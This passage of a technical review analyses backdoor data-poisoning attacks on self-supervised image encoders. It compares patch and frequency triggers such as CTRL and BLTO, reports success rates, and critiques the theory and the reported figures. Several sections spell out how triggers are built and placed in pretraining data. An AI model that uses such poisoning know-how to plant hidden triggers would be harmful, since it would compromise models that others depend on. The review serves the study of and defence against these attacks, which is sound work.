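Restricting the patch to one view removed about 93% of the false positives that poisoning had added and restored the lost accuracy. Adding the images from random classes did not make the attack work again.

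This result is strong evidence against the simple account. If pulling a patched view towards a clean one created the backdoor, an attack made up entirely of such pairs should have been at least as strong as the usual one. Saha and colleagues conclude that the attack probably depends on the patch being present in both views. Their explanation is that the patch looks almost the same each time, so the encoder can easily match the views by detecting it. Because the patch occurs only on target-class images, the encoder then represents it as part of that class's usual surroundings.

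One-sided pairs may fail because both views in this experiment usually show the bird. The encoder can match the views through the bird, and any response to the patch makes the match worse. The loss would therefore train the encoder to ignore the patch, just as it trains it to ignore changes of colour. If so, one-sided pairs would also weaken the usual attack. The corner patch would be affected in two ways, since nearly all the pairs that contain it are one-sided: it would rarely appear in both views, and the other pairs would train the encoder to ignore it.

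The experiment leaves several things open:

- **Dose.** The one-view condition halved the number of patched images entering training. Some of the drop may come from this, because MoCo v2's false positives fell by almost three quarters when the poisoning rate was halved from 1% to 0.5%. A fairer control would have used twice as many one-sided images.
- **Dilution.** In the last condition, the images from random classes taught the encoder the patch but also broke its exclusive tie to the target class. The failure may be due to that broken tie as much as to the one-sided pairs.
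- **Method.** Only MoCo v2 was tested. BYOL has no negative pairs and responded much more strongly to the usual attack, so it might behave differently.
- **Content of the views.** The result does not cover pairs in which one view shows the trigger without the target object and the other shows the object without the trigger. Such a pair has no shared object to match, and Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, build composite images to produce exactly this situation.

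The opposite experiment, putting the patch in both views of every pair, is also missing. It would show whether such pairs are enough alone or whether the usual attack needs the mixture of pairs that random cropping produces.

### Which images carry the patch

If the encoder learns the patch as part of a class's usual surroundings, adding the patch to images from many classes should keep the encoder from associating it with any one of them. Saha and colleagues patched 5% of the ImageNet-100 training images, chosen at random from all classes, and pretrained MoCo v2 on the result. This came to about 6,500 patched images, ten times as many as in their usual attack. Average accuracy on patched test images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for an unpoisoned encoder. This drop of 4.9 percentage points was slightly larger than the 4.5-point drop in the usual attack.

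The effect varied widely around this average. One of the five triggers lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 30.6%, three lowered it by between 1.7 and 4.1 percentage points, and one had no effect. An encoder can evidently learn to respond to a patch that isn't associated with any particular class, but whether it does depends on the pattern.

They also tried an intermediate case on the full ImageNet. They patched a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cats to jaguars, so that 0.1% of the dataset carried the trigger. Five of the ten classes that received the most misclassified patched images were cats, including Egyptian cat with 1,538 images, tabby cat with 608 and tiger cat with 561. The paper gives no matching counts for an unpoisoned encoder, but the concentration on cats would be hard to explain if the patch had no link to them. It fits the co-occurrence account, in which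 the encoder associates the patch with whatever the patched images have in common, which here was a broad kind of animal.

### Pretraining that does not compare views

Jigsaw and RotNet, which don't train the model to represent two views of an image similarly, barely responded to the patch, but their poor features made that comparison weak. Saha and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with ten times as many labels for the final classifier. Clean accuracy rose to 36% for Jigsaw and 40% for RotNet, and poisoning no longer caused a small increase in false positives, which went from 48 without poisoning to 46 with it for Jigsaw and from 35 to 32 for RotNet. Adding labels had made the attack stronger for all three contrastive methods.

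RotNet did learn something about the patch, though. In the repeat, poisoning lowered its average accuracy on patched images from 34.6% to 26.6%, with falls of about 7 to 17 points for seven of the ten triggers. This is probably because RotNet trains the network to predict how far each image has been rotated, and the patch rotates with the image. The encoder can therefore predict the angle from the orientation of the patch's coloured grid, without connecting the patch to a class. Jigsaw's accuracy on patched images hardly changed (31.2% and 30.5%).

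With the masked autoencoder, false positives rose from 13 to 82, and even the strongest pair, "gas mask" and its trigger, produced only 291. These results are harder to compare with those of the other methods because Saha and colleagues retrained the whole network after a linear classifier did poorly on its features. They suggest that this retraining may have weakened the attack. The encoder was also a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of small tiles), whereas the contrastive encoders were ResNet-18s.

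Some evidence suggests that retraining does not by itself erase a backdoor. Li and colleagues tested their own trigger using SimCLR on CIFAR-10. When they retrained the whole network instead of the final classifier alone, the attack's success rate fell from 67.3% to 65.1% at one trigger strength, and from 86.3% to 71.7% at a higher one. The drop could be larger for a patch in a masked autoencoder, since both the trigger and the encoder are of a different kind.

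Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, avoided the problem by training only a classifier on top of the encoder. They pretrained a masked autoencoder on 20 ImageNet classes after pasting a 50×50 patch on 4.5% of the dataset, which was about 90% of the airliner images. They measured how often patched test images were classified as aeroplanes, both on the same 20 classes and on two other ten-class datasets. In a second version of the attack, every poisoned image carried nine copies of the patch.

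| Test images | One patch, unpoisoned encoder | One patch, poisoned encoder | Nine patches, unpoisoned encoder | Nine patches, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ImageNet classes | 9.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 61.0% |
| STL10 | 15.1% | 28.9% | 17.5% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.2% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 98.9% |

A single patch thus had a modest effect on two of the three datasets, even though the method does not match views. On CIFAR-10, the unpoisoned column shows that the clean encoder already classified half the patched images as aeroplanes, so the 53% success rate is a gain of less than three points.

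The patch's position made little difference. On STL10 the success rate was 28.9% at a random position, 26.7% in the centre and 26.9% on the target object. Masking hides every part of an image equally often, so unlike cropping, it does not favour a central patch. The comparison did not include a corner patch, and it does not show what a central patch would do in contrastive pretraining.

Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of the single patch to masking, which hides 75% of each training image. However, the method masks tiles of 16×16 pixels, and a 50×50 patch touches at least 16 of them, so masking hides the whole patch only about 1% of the time. Another possible explanation is that the network can reconstruct the hidden pieces of the patch from the visible ones, and so would have little reason to connect the patch to the aeroplane around it.

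The nine-patch attack also differs greatly from a small local trigger. If the patches don't overlap, they cover about 45% of the image and hide much of the object. Three copies, covering about 15%, still achieved 96% success on CIFAR-10. But on STL10, nine smaller patches of 30×30 pixels, covering about 16%, achieved only 25.6%.

Other changes mattered just as much. With nine plain white squares instead of coloured grids, the success rate on STL10 was 7.2%, below that of the unpoisoned encoder. One coloured grid succeeded 62.7% of the time on STL10 but never on CIFAR-10 or the ImageNet classes. The attack transferred poorly to a second masked method, CAE. A single patch raised CAE's rate by less than three percentage points on any dataset, and nine patches raised it from 34.5% to 52.0% on CIFAR-10 but only from 12.5% to 15.7% on STL10.

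These results weaken the claim that a patch attack requires view matching. A masked autoencoder can learn a strong backdoor from repeated patches, at least when most images in the target class contain them. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, a single small patch had the largest effects on view-matching methods, but no experiment has changed the training objective while keeping the network, dataset and final classifier the same.

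### Newer and larger encoders

Most of this evidence comes from ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) retested the patch attack of Saha and colleagues with four contrastive methods, also using ResNet-18. At 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the success rate ranged from about 13% for MoCo v2 to 39% for BYOL, which also had the lowest and highest rates in the original experiments. On ImageNet-100, the success rate stayed close to chance.

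Many users now take their features from DINO and its successor DINOv2, which train large vision transformers without labels. DINO trains one copy of a network to match another copy's output on different crops of an image, so it does align views. Searches for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that placed patches in the pretraining data of a DINO-style encoder. The nearest results concern other threats or other kinds of training:

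- *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches fooled a DINO encoder's person classifier 99.97% of the time. These were adversarial patches, optimised to mislead a finished model, and the training data were clean.
- *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports 100% attack success on four vision transformers. But CLIP learns from captions as well as images, and the triggers were concepts such as "engine" instead of patches.
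- *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, lists DINOv2 among the public models that a defender could use, not as a target of the attack.

In such a test, many of DINO's pairs would probably have the patch in only one crop, because DINO compares small crops with large ones, and a small crop will usually miss a local patch that the large crop contains. Having the patch in only one crop nearly eliminated the attack on MoCo v2. However, DINO also compares large crops with each other, and those would often both contain the patch.

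## Mathematical models and measurements of the encoder during training

Cropping explains why a patch in the corner fails, but not why a large patch fails, since almost every crop contains part of a large patch. Several groups have therefore studied how the encoder processes a trigger that remains in the crop. Li and colleagues modelled how alignment could associate the trigger with the target class. Sun and colleagues argue that uniformity weakens this association, and Chen and colleagues argue that the test image's own features outweigh the trigger.

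### A triggered image as a mixture

In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues treat the features of a triggered image as a weighted average. Let $x$ be a clean image of the target class, such as a bird, let $r$ be the trigger, and let $x_*$ be the bird with the trigger added. The model assumes that

$$
f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)
$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the trigger's share of the features. A barely visible trigger has an $\alpha$ near 0, and a trigger that drowns out the bird has an $\alpha$ near 1.

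Contrastive pretraining increases the similarity between two views of the triggered bird, $x_*$ and $x_*^{+}$. Let $s_{xx}$ be the similarity between the bird's features in the two views, and $s_{rr}$ the similarity between the trigger's. Let $s_{xr}$ and $s_{rx}$ be the similarities between the bird's features in one view and the trigger's in the other. Multiplying out the two mixtures then gives a total similarity of

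$$
(1-\alpha)^2 s_{xx} + \alpha^2 s_{rr} + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(s_{xr} + s_{rx})
$$

The term in $(1-\alpha)^2$ compares the bird with itself, and the term in $\alpha^2$ compares the trigger with itself. The terms in $s_{xr}$ and $s_{rx}$ are cross terms, which compare the trigger with the bird. Training can raise the total without labels by making the trigger's features more like a bird's. The cross terms carry half the total weight when $\alpha$ is 0.5 but only 18% when it is 0.1, so linking a faint trigger to birds raises the total only a little.

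### The theorem and its lower bound

Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem about test images. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to an image $\tilde{x}$ from another class, such as a bus. The theorem bounds how similar the triggered image $\tilde{x}_*$ must be to a clean image of a bird.

The proof makes two assumptions about a well-trained encoder. The alignment assumption is that two views of the same image have a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small, and that augmentation does not change the trigger's features at all. The uniformity assumption is that the encoder spreads images evenly over the sphere. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all pairs of different images are then close to perpendicular, with a similarity near 0.

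By the alignment assumption, the sum above is at least $1-\epsilon$. The bird's comparison with itself can contribute at most $(1-\alpha)^2$ and the trigger's at most $\alpha^2$. Since $1-(1-\alpha)^2-\alpha^2 = 2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, the cross terms have to supply the rest, which requires

$$
f(x)^{\top} f(r) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}
$$

The similarity between the triggered bus and the bird is $(1-\alpha)f(\tilde{x})^{\top}f(x) + \alpha f(r)^{\top}f(x)$. The uniformity assumption makes the bus-to-bird part zero on average. Only the trigger-to-bird part remains, so

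$$
\mathbb{E}\left[f(\tilde{x}_*)^{\top} f(x)\right] \;\geq\; \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}
$$

The bound peaks at $\alpha = 1-\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the peak is about 0.55, at $\alpha = 0.78$, and the bound is about 0.23 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and −0.05 at $\alpha = 0.95$. Li and colleagues conclude that a trigger can be too weak to matter or so strong that it dominates the image and is no longer associated with the target class. This would explain why large patches fail.

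### Problems with the assumptions

The theorem gives only a lower bound on the similarity, so it does not predict that the tie weakens. The bound can fall while the similarity itself keeps rising. At $\alpha = 0.95$ it guarantees only that the similarity is at least −0.05, which is compatible with a value of 0.9. The fall in the bound also depends on $\epsilon$ being above zero and staying the same for triggers of every strength. If $\epsilon$ were 0, the bound would equal $\alpha$ and would never fall.

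A more serious problem is that the model never rescales the mixture to length one, although contrastive methods compare vectors after rescaling. Suppose the bird and the trigger have unrelated features, at right angles, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The mixture then has a squared length of 0.5, so even two identical views of the triggered bird have a product of only 0.5. The assumption that this product is at least 0.9 can hold only if the trigger's features already resemble the bird's, so the tie between trigger and bird comes from the assumption itself. After rescaling, the two identical views have a similarity of exactly 1, and alignment is perfect even though the trigger's and bird's features are unrelated.

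Some incentive remains when the bird's own views match imperfectly. If their similarity is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, raising the trigger's similarity to the bird from 0 to 0.5 increases the rescaled match from 0.90 to 0.93. Without rescaling, the product would rise from 0.45 to 0.70, so the model gets the direction of the effect right but greatly exaggerates its size.

The assumption of linear mixing is also doubtful for patches. Li and colleagues note that it holds only approximately, and only for encoders that turn blended images into blended features. CTRL's trigger is a kind of blending because it adds a faint change at fixed frequencies across the whole picture, whereas a patch replaces the pixels beneath it and leaves the rest unchanged. In addition, $\alpha$ is not a constant that the attacker sets, because training can make the encoder give the trigger more weight or ignore it.

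Random cropping breaks the assumption that augmentation leaves the trigger unchanged. If one view contains the patch and the other does not, the model gives a similarity of

$$
(1-\alpha)\,f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+}) + \alpha\,f(r)^{\top}f(x^{+})
$$

This expression also has a cross term. If the similarity must be at least $1-\epsilon$, then the trigger's similarity to the bird must be at least $1-\epsilon/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is 0.8, the same value the model gives when the trigger is in both views. The model therefore predicts that a patch in only one view works about as well as a patch in both. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, a patch in only one view barely worked, probably because the encoder learned to ignore it. Ignoring the patch amounts to lowering $\alpha$, which the model does not allow.

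The two assumptions also conflict with each other. If the vectors of all different images were at right angles, those of different birds would be too, and no trigger vector can be close to many vectors at right angles to one another. Its average similarity to 500 of them, the number of poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 experiments, could be at most about 0.04. Real encoders avoid this conflict because they cluster images of the same class. But it illustrates how uniformity could weaken a backdoor, since a single trigger can't resemble all the poisoned bird images as closely when the encoder spreads them more evenly.

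### The uniformity explanation

Sun and colleagues argue that uniformity pushes the poisoned images apart during training, which penalizes the encoder for responding to a trigger that makes them more alike.

A rough calculation for SimCLR gives the size of this penalty. In a batch of 512 images with 1% poisoning, about five images carry the trigger. Each view of a poisoned image then has 1,022 negatives, eight of which also carry the trigger. The calculation assumes that matching views have identical features and unrelated views have a similarity of 0. If the encoder gives every triggered view the same features instead of keeping the five images apart, the loss for each of those views rises by the amounts below. The last two columns show how the victim's temperature affected BLTO, Sun and colleagues' proposed trigger, which a trained network adapts to each image.

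| Temperature | Extra loss from identical triggered features (calculated) | BLTO success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 90.9% | 85.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 96.8% | 89.4% |

The experimental figures in the table correct for an apparent swap between the contents of two tables in the paper. The paper's table labelled as the temperature test gives a success rate of 12.2% at the default temperature of 0.2, although the main result at that setting is 91.3%. The table labelled as a comparison of attacks on MoCo contains that 91.3%, along with the matching clean accuracy. Swapping them back also removes the impossible 90.9% success rate for an unpoisoned MoCo encoder. The MoCo results become 10.2% without poisoning, 12.2% for the patch, 26.8% for CTRL and 81.9% for BLTO. The corrected figures show that temperature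 has only a mild effect on BLTO, rather than the extreme effect suggested by the printed tables.

The direction of that effect fits the uniformity explanation, since BLTO did better at temperatures where the uniformity penalty is small. But BLTO is a poor test case because its pattern can differ from image to image, which Sun and colleagues suggest reduces the penalty. Temperature also changes everything else the encoder learns. Testing a fixed patch at different temperatures would be more informative, but neither Sun and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a test.

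The calculation might explain part of the disagreement over the patch's success rate on CIFAR-10, where Sun and colleagues used a lower temperature for SimCLR than Li and colleagues and got a lower rate. It cannot explain the disagreement on CIFAR-100, where Sun and colleagues got the higher rate. The penalty is also hard to interpret, because the loss acts on the projection head's output, while the final classifier uses the encoder's features from before that head.

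### Similarity and losses under three attacks

To support their explanation, Sun and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with the patch, CTRL or BLTO and trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR for 800 epochs. At every epoch they added the trigger to training images, averaged the features and measured the cosine similarity between this average and the average for the target class, "truck". They divided the result by the mean similarity to all ten class averages. A value of 1 means that the triggered images are no closer to trucks than to the ten classes on average.

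BLTO reached a high value during training, but the patch and CTRL never did. The success rates followed the same order, at 20.8% for the patch, 32.2% for CTRL and 91.3% for BLTO. The patch's low values throughout training suggest that the encoder never formed a strong connection between the patch and trucks, rather than forming one early and losing it later.

Sun and colleagues also tracked the alignment and uniformity losses of the triggered images alone. BLTO had the lowest alignment loss, so the two views of each triggered image matched best. It also had a much higher uniformity loss than the other two triggers, meaning that its images were bunched more closely together. The researchers found a similar pattern with BYOL and SimSiam, and they conclude that a successful trigger has to keep the poisoned images together even though uniformity pushes them apart.

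These curves are evidence of a correlation. The three triggers differ in how much of the image they cover, how well they survive augmentation and whether they vary between images, and any of these differences could affect both the losses and the success rate. Causation could also run the other way, because an attack that succeeds for any reason gathers the triggered images in one region of the feature space, which raises their uniformity loss. BLTO's training also directly rewards similarity between triggered and target-class images, which partly explains their closeness.

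To isolate the effect of uniformity, a researcher could keep the patch, the augmentation and the dataset fixed and change only how strongly training pushes the embeddings of poisoned images apart. For example, they could stop SimCLR from treating two patched images as negatives for each other. If uniformity limits the patch's success rate, that rate should then rise sharply.

Existing comparisons between methods give mixed support. The patch worked better against BYOL, which has no negative pairs, than against MoCo v2, both in the original experiments and in the 2026 retest by Dai and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues, however, the patch succeeded more often against SimCLR, which has negative pairs, than against BYOL or SimSiam. The 20×20 patch failed as completely against BYOL as against the other methods. Explicit comparison with other patched images cannot be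 the cause in BYOL, which makes no such comparison, but whatever prevents collapse there could have a similar effect.

CTRL is also hard to reconcile with the uniformity explanation. It makes the same frequency change in every image, so uniformity should penalise it much as it does a patch. Yet in the 2023 comparison of supervised and contrastive attacks, CTRL succeeded 98.3% of the time with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. Uniformity may weaken a fixed trigger, but such a trigger can still work.

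### The test image's own features

Chen and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of existing attacks to the poisoned training images, which all show the target class. The encoder therefore never learns how to represent a patched image of another class, such as a panda. At test time it still detects the panda and the trees behind it, and these features can outweigh the patch.

They express this by splitting the features $v$ of a triggered image into a part that points towards a target-class image $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

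$$
v = (v^{\top}u)\,u + v_{\perp}
$$

In their account, ordinary poisoning increases the part along $u$ but does nothing to suppress $v_{\perp}$, which encodes the panda. Strictly, when $v$ has length one, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to 1, so increasing one always shrinks the other. It is more useful to ask whether training removes the differences between triggered pandas, buses and dogs. Chen and colleagues found that training does remove them when an attacker controls training and pairs triggered images of other classes with target-class images.

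The mixing model also raises the concern that a small patch that survives cropping may acquire a real connection to the target class and still be too weak to change the classifier's answer. At $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the theorem guarantees a similarity of only 0.23 between the triggered bus and a bird. If the trigger has nothing in common with buses, the triggered bus has a similarity of about 0.7 to its own clean version, so a classifier would probably still call it a bus. The guaranteed similarity to the bird exceeds the similarity to the clean bus only when $\alpha$ is between about 0.56 and 0.94.

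### How quickly the loss on poisoned images falls

In their 2023 comparison, Li and colleagues measured how encoders treat poisoned images during and after training. Most of their curves use CTRL's frequency trigger. For the 5×5 patch at random positions, they report learning speed, overlap in feature space and the effect of patch size, but not how much image information the features retain.

In supervised training, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for every trigger, and for some triggers it dropped to almost zero within the first few epochs. The gap was largest on CIFAR-100, where the objects are harder to learn. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at nearly the same rate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, although the loss on poisoned images was slightly lower on the last two.

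The patch behaved in the same way. A filtering test flagged the training images whose loss fell unusually fast. When it flagged 1% of CIFAR-10, it caught 93.6% of the patched images in supervised training but only 0.8% in contrastive training, about as many as random selection would catch.

Li and colleagues infer that a supervised network learns the trigger from the poisoned images and the objects from the clean ones, as two separate tasks. A contrastive encoder has to learn both from the poisoned images. If those images show birds, for example, the encoder connects them to other bird images through the bird and to one another through the trigger.

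The two kinds of loss measure different things, so the curves alone do not prove this. A supervised network can achieve a low loss on a poisoned image as soon as it recognises the trigger, because the trigger predicts the label. To achieve a low contrastive loss, the network must identify which of about a thousand views comes from the same photograph, and the trigger only narrows the choice to the few poisoned images in the batch.

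At the temperature of 0.5 used here, though, recognising only the trigger would lower the loss on poisoned images almost as much as recognising each image perfectly. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, the loss starts at about 6.93 and would fall to 4.99 with the trigger alone, compared with 4.94 with perfect recognition. If the encoder had responded strongly to the trigger early in training, the loss on poisoned images should therefore have dropped early. It did not, which suggests that the encoder did not learn the trigger much sooner than the other cues. Those cues may also be easy to learn, such as the colours that two crops share.

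Li and colleagues also reintroduced labels by taking a SimCLR encoder that already contained the frequency backdoor and retraining the whole network on 50 clean labelled images per class plus 50 poisoned images of the target class. The loss now fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. This supports the view that labels make the trigger a shortcut, although the encoder had already learned the trigger, which gave it an advantage on the poisoned images.

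### Overlap between triggered and target-class features

A supervised network can give two groups of images the same label while keeping them apart in feature space. The CTRL paper reports a supervised network trained on 1% poisoned data, on which the attack success rate was 100%. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, the triggered images and the clean target-class images formed separate clusters. In the same kind of plot for SimCLR, the clusters overlapped heavily. The supervised attack poisoned images of all classes, whereas the contrastive attack poisoned only the target class, so the plots do not isolate the effect of the training method. The 2023 comparison removed this difference for the frequency trigger, and the features still separated under supervised training and overlapped under contrastive training.

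Such plots can distort distances, so Li and colleagues also calculated an entanglement ratio, which counts neighbours in the full feature space. They defined it differently in the two papers.

The CTRL paper counts the neighbours of triggered images. It takes 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 class and makes ten augmented copies of each. It then adds the trigger to 1,000 other images from all classes and finds the 100 augmented copies nearest to each triggered image. The entanglement ratio is the average share of these neighbours that belong to the target class. At 100%, all of these neighbours are target-class images, whatever class the triggered image came from.

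In the 2023 paper, the count starts from clean images of the target class and looks for triggered ones nearby. Li and colleagues put 800 triggered images into the pool as if they were an extra class, $c^{*}$. For a set $D^{t}$ of clean target-class images and $k$ nearest neighbours, the ratio for any class $c$ is

$$
\mathrm{ER}(f,c) = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D^{t}}\left[\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } f(x) \text{ that belong to } c\right]
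$$

If the triggered images mix freely with the target class, the ratio for $c^{*}$ should be about as high as the ratio for the target class. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, both were around 31%, whereas each of the 101 groups would get about 1% if neighbours were random. In the supervised networks, the ratio for $c^{*}$ was no higher than for an unrelated class. Contrastive training also produced more overlap than supervised training when the trigger was a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10. Contrastive encoders using ResNet-50, ShuffleNet and MobileNet showed a similar overlap for the frequency trigger.

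The 2023 version of the ratio has a weakness that the CTRL version avoids. Li and colleagues use "poisoning" data to mean both triggered training images, which all come from the target class, and triggered test images from other classes. If the 800 added images were triggered birds, an encoder that ignored the trigger would also place them among the birds and get a high ratio. The stated sample sizes are puzzling too. The method calls for 800 added images and 1,000 clean images of the target class, but CIFAR-100 has 600 images per class. The researchers may have used augmented copies or smaller samples for that dataset.

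Li and colleagues also traced the frequency trigger through the layers of a SimCLR encoder by cutting the network off at successive points and training a classifier on the output at each one.

| Where the network was cut | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, block 1 | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Layer 3, block 2 | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Layer 4, block 1 | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Layer 4, block 2 | 83.1% | 86.4% |

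The attack became effective in the same layers where object recognition improved. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the encoder extracts the trigger and the object together. They do not give the same figures for a supervised network, which might also become more vulnerable with depth, so the table does not show how contrastive encoders differ from supervised ones.

### What happens as the trigger gets stronger

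Supervised and self-supervised training differed most clearly when Li and colleagues varied the strength of the frequency trigger from 0 to 1,000. With supervised training, attack success rose quickly to about 100% and stayed there. With SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, it rose to 100% and then dropped quickly. The entanglement ratio rose and fell similarly. In the earlier CTRL experiments, the ratio began to fall sooner than the success rate, perhaps because triggered images can move some distance from the target class before the classifier assigns them to another.

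The patch-size test showed the same contrast, so the rise and fall does not depend on a whole-image trigger. However, Li and colleagues tested only five patch sizes and did not report the entanglement ratio for each.

To find out what a stronger trigger does to the features, they estimated mutual information, the amount that one set of features reveals about another. They compared the features of 2,000 clean images with the features of the same images after adding the frequency trigger. For each image, the method finds the fifth-nearest neighbour when both sets of features have to match, then counts how many images lie within that range in each set separately. The estimate is

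$$
I(X;X') = \psi(k) - \frac{1}{k} - \left\langle \psi(n_X) + \psi(n_{X'}) \right\rangle + \psi(N)
$$

$k$ is 5, $N$ is 2,000, $n_X$ and $n_{X'}$ are the two counts, the angle brackets denote an average over images, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the trigger leaves each image recognisable, the same images are neighbours in both sets and the counts stay small; with both at 5, the estimate is about 5.9. If the trigger makes the encoder give all images similar representations, nearly all 2,000 fall within range in the triggered set and the estimate drops to about zero.

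With supervised training, this value fell quickly to its minimum as the trigger got stronger, while attack success stayed high. The network could discard the object and still give the attacker's answer. In the contrastive encoders, the value fell gradually, and the attack worked best while some of the image's content remained. Li and colleagues conclude that a contrastive backdoor needs enough trigger to connect the poisoned images to one another and enough image content to connect them to the target class. The absolute values are not very reliable, because ResNet-18 features contain 512 numbers and the estimates, which are based on neighbours, work poorly with so many dimensions and only 2,000 images.

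The drop in success probably originates in training. In those curves, the trigger had the same strength in the training and test images. In another experiment in the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues kept the training trigger at a strength of 50 and raised only the test trigger, from 50 to 250. Success with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 increased from 36% to 99%. Once the encoder had connected a moderate trigger to the target class, a stronger one at test time helped, at least within that range. If the training trigger hides the bird, the encoder may never make the connection.

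The arrangement of triggered images in feature space may explain why large patches scored close to 0% instead of the 10% expected from an unpoisoned model. In a SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues found that triggered images formed a much tighter cluster than any clean class. A classifier will tend to assign such a cluster to a single class, so the attack succeeds almost every time if the cluster lies among the target-class images and almost never if it lies elsewhere. Li and colleagues measured a trigger that worked, however, so it is only a guess that a 20×20 patch produces a similar cluster away from the target class. The tight cluster also limits how much uniformity can explain, because uniformity had not scattered the triggered images in this encoder.

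## Attack trials with whole-image triggers

A faint trigger spread over the whole image avoids the patch's most basic weakness, because every crop contains part of it. Researchers have tried two kinds in contrastive pretraining. Frequency triggers add a regular pattern to the image, and optimised triggers come from a neural network that the attacker trains against a simulated victim. Both beat the patch in the original experiments, but later reruns got very different success rates, and the best-known optimised trigger can also fool encoders trained on clean data.

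### How a frequency trigger changes an image

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes a picture as a sum of regular wave patterns. It gives each wave a number, called a coefficient, that measures how strongly the wave is present. For a picture of $M \times N$ pixels with values $f(i,j)$, the coefficient of the wave with frequencies $u$ and $v$ is

$$
F(u,v) = c(u)\,c(v)\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} f(i,j)\,\cos\left[\frac{(i+0.5)\pi u}{M}\right]\cos\left[\frac{(j+0.5)\pi v}{N}\right]
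$$

The frequencies $u$ and $v$ set how quickly the wave alternates down and across the picture. The scaling factor $c(u)$ is $\sqrt{1/M}$ when $u$ is zero and $\sqrt{2/M}$ otherwise, and $c(v)$ follows the same rule with $N$. Adding all the waves back together recovers the original picture. If an attacker raises one coefficient first, the sum is the original picture plus a faint wave across all of it.

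Li and colleagues' CTRL attack uses two such waves. It first separates the image into a brightness channel and two colour channels. It then raises the coefficients at frequencies 15 and 31 in the colour channels and converts the image back. The attacker does this to images of the target class before pretraining, and later to any test image that should activate the backdoor.

The pattern survives cropping because it repeats. On a row of 32 pixels, the wave at frequency 15 repeats about every 4.3 pixels and the wave at frequency 31 about every 2.1 pixels. A crop 16 pixels wide still contains almost four repeats of the slower wave and almost eight of the faster one. Stretching that crop back to full size doubles the spacing, so the encoder has to recognise the pattern at several scales.

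Li and colleagues chose the colour channels because people are less sensitive to changes in colour than in brightness. The change is also small. On a 32×32 image, $c(u)\,c(v)$ is 1/16 for these waves. If the paper's "magnitude" is the amount added to a coefficient, the magnitude of 50 used for poisoning shifts each colour channel by at most about 3 levels out of 255 per wave.

CTRL hides its trigger in the image's colours, so the trigger is lost when the victim's augmentation turns a view grey, which happens to 20% of views. Both views keep their colours in 64% of pairs, and exactly one does in another 32%. In the patch experiments on MoCo v2, pairs with the trigger in only one view did almost nothing for the attack, so about a third of CTRL's pairs may be wasted.

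### CTRL's success rates

Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images and got these success rates:

| Dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

CTRL beat the randomly placed patch in all nine combinations. The margins were widest on CIFAR-100, where the patch never passed 7%. None of CTRL's nine rates comes close to the 99% that the paper's introduction gives for CIFAR-10.

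The attacks in the table already use a stronger trigger at test time, with a magnitude of 100, than in the poisoned training images, where it is 50. In the test-strength experiment described earlier, the success rate with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 was 36% when both magnitudes were 50, and it reached 99% only at a test magnitude of 250. By the same calculation as before, a magnitude of 250 shifts the colour channels by up to 16 levels per wave. The stronger trigger never appears in the training data, but someone checking the images sent to the finished classifier might notice it.

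The individual figures are also unstable. Another of the paper's tables gives 67.3% for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 at magnitude 50, almost twice the 36%. Li and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing which target-class images to poison, one random and two based on the images' position in feature space. On CIFAR-100, success rates across the three methods ranged from 55% to 78% for SimCLR, 42% to 65% for BYOL and 54% to 84% for SimSiam. But 1% of CIFAR-100, the share poisoned, is as many images as the target class contains. If the poisoned images all came from the training set, the three methods must have picked the same ones, and the differences of 22 to 30 percentage points give a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs.

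That variation matters for the test of different networks. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 85.3% of the time on ResNet-18, 79.8% on MobileNet-V2, 54.8% on SqueezeNet and 38.3% on ShuffleNet-V2. Li and colleagues conclude that CTRL is insensitive to the choice of encoder, but that is hard to accept when the success rate falls by more than half. Some of the drop could be chance, and it would take repeated runs to tell how much.

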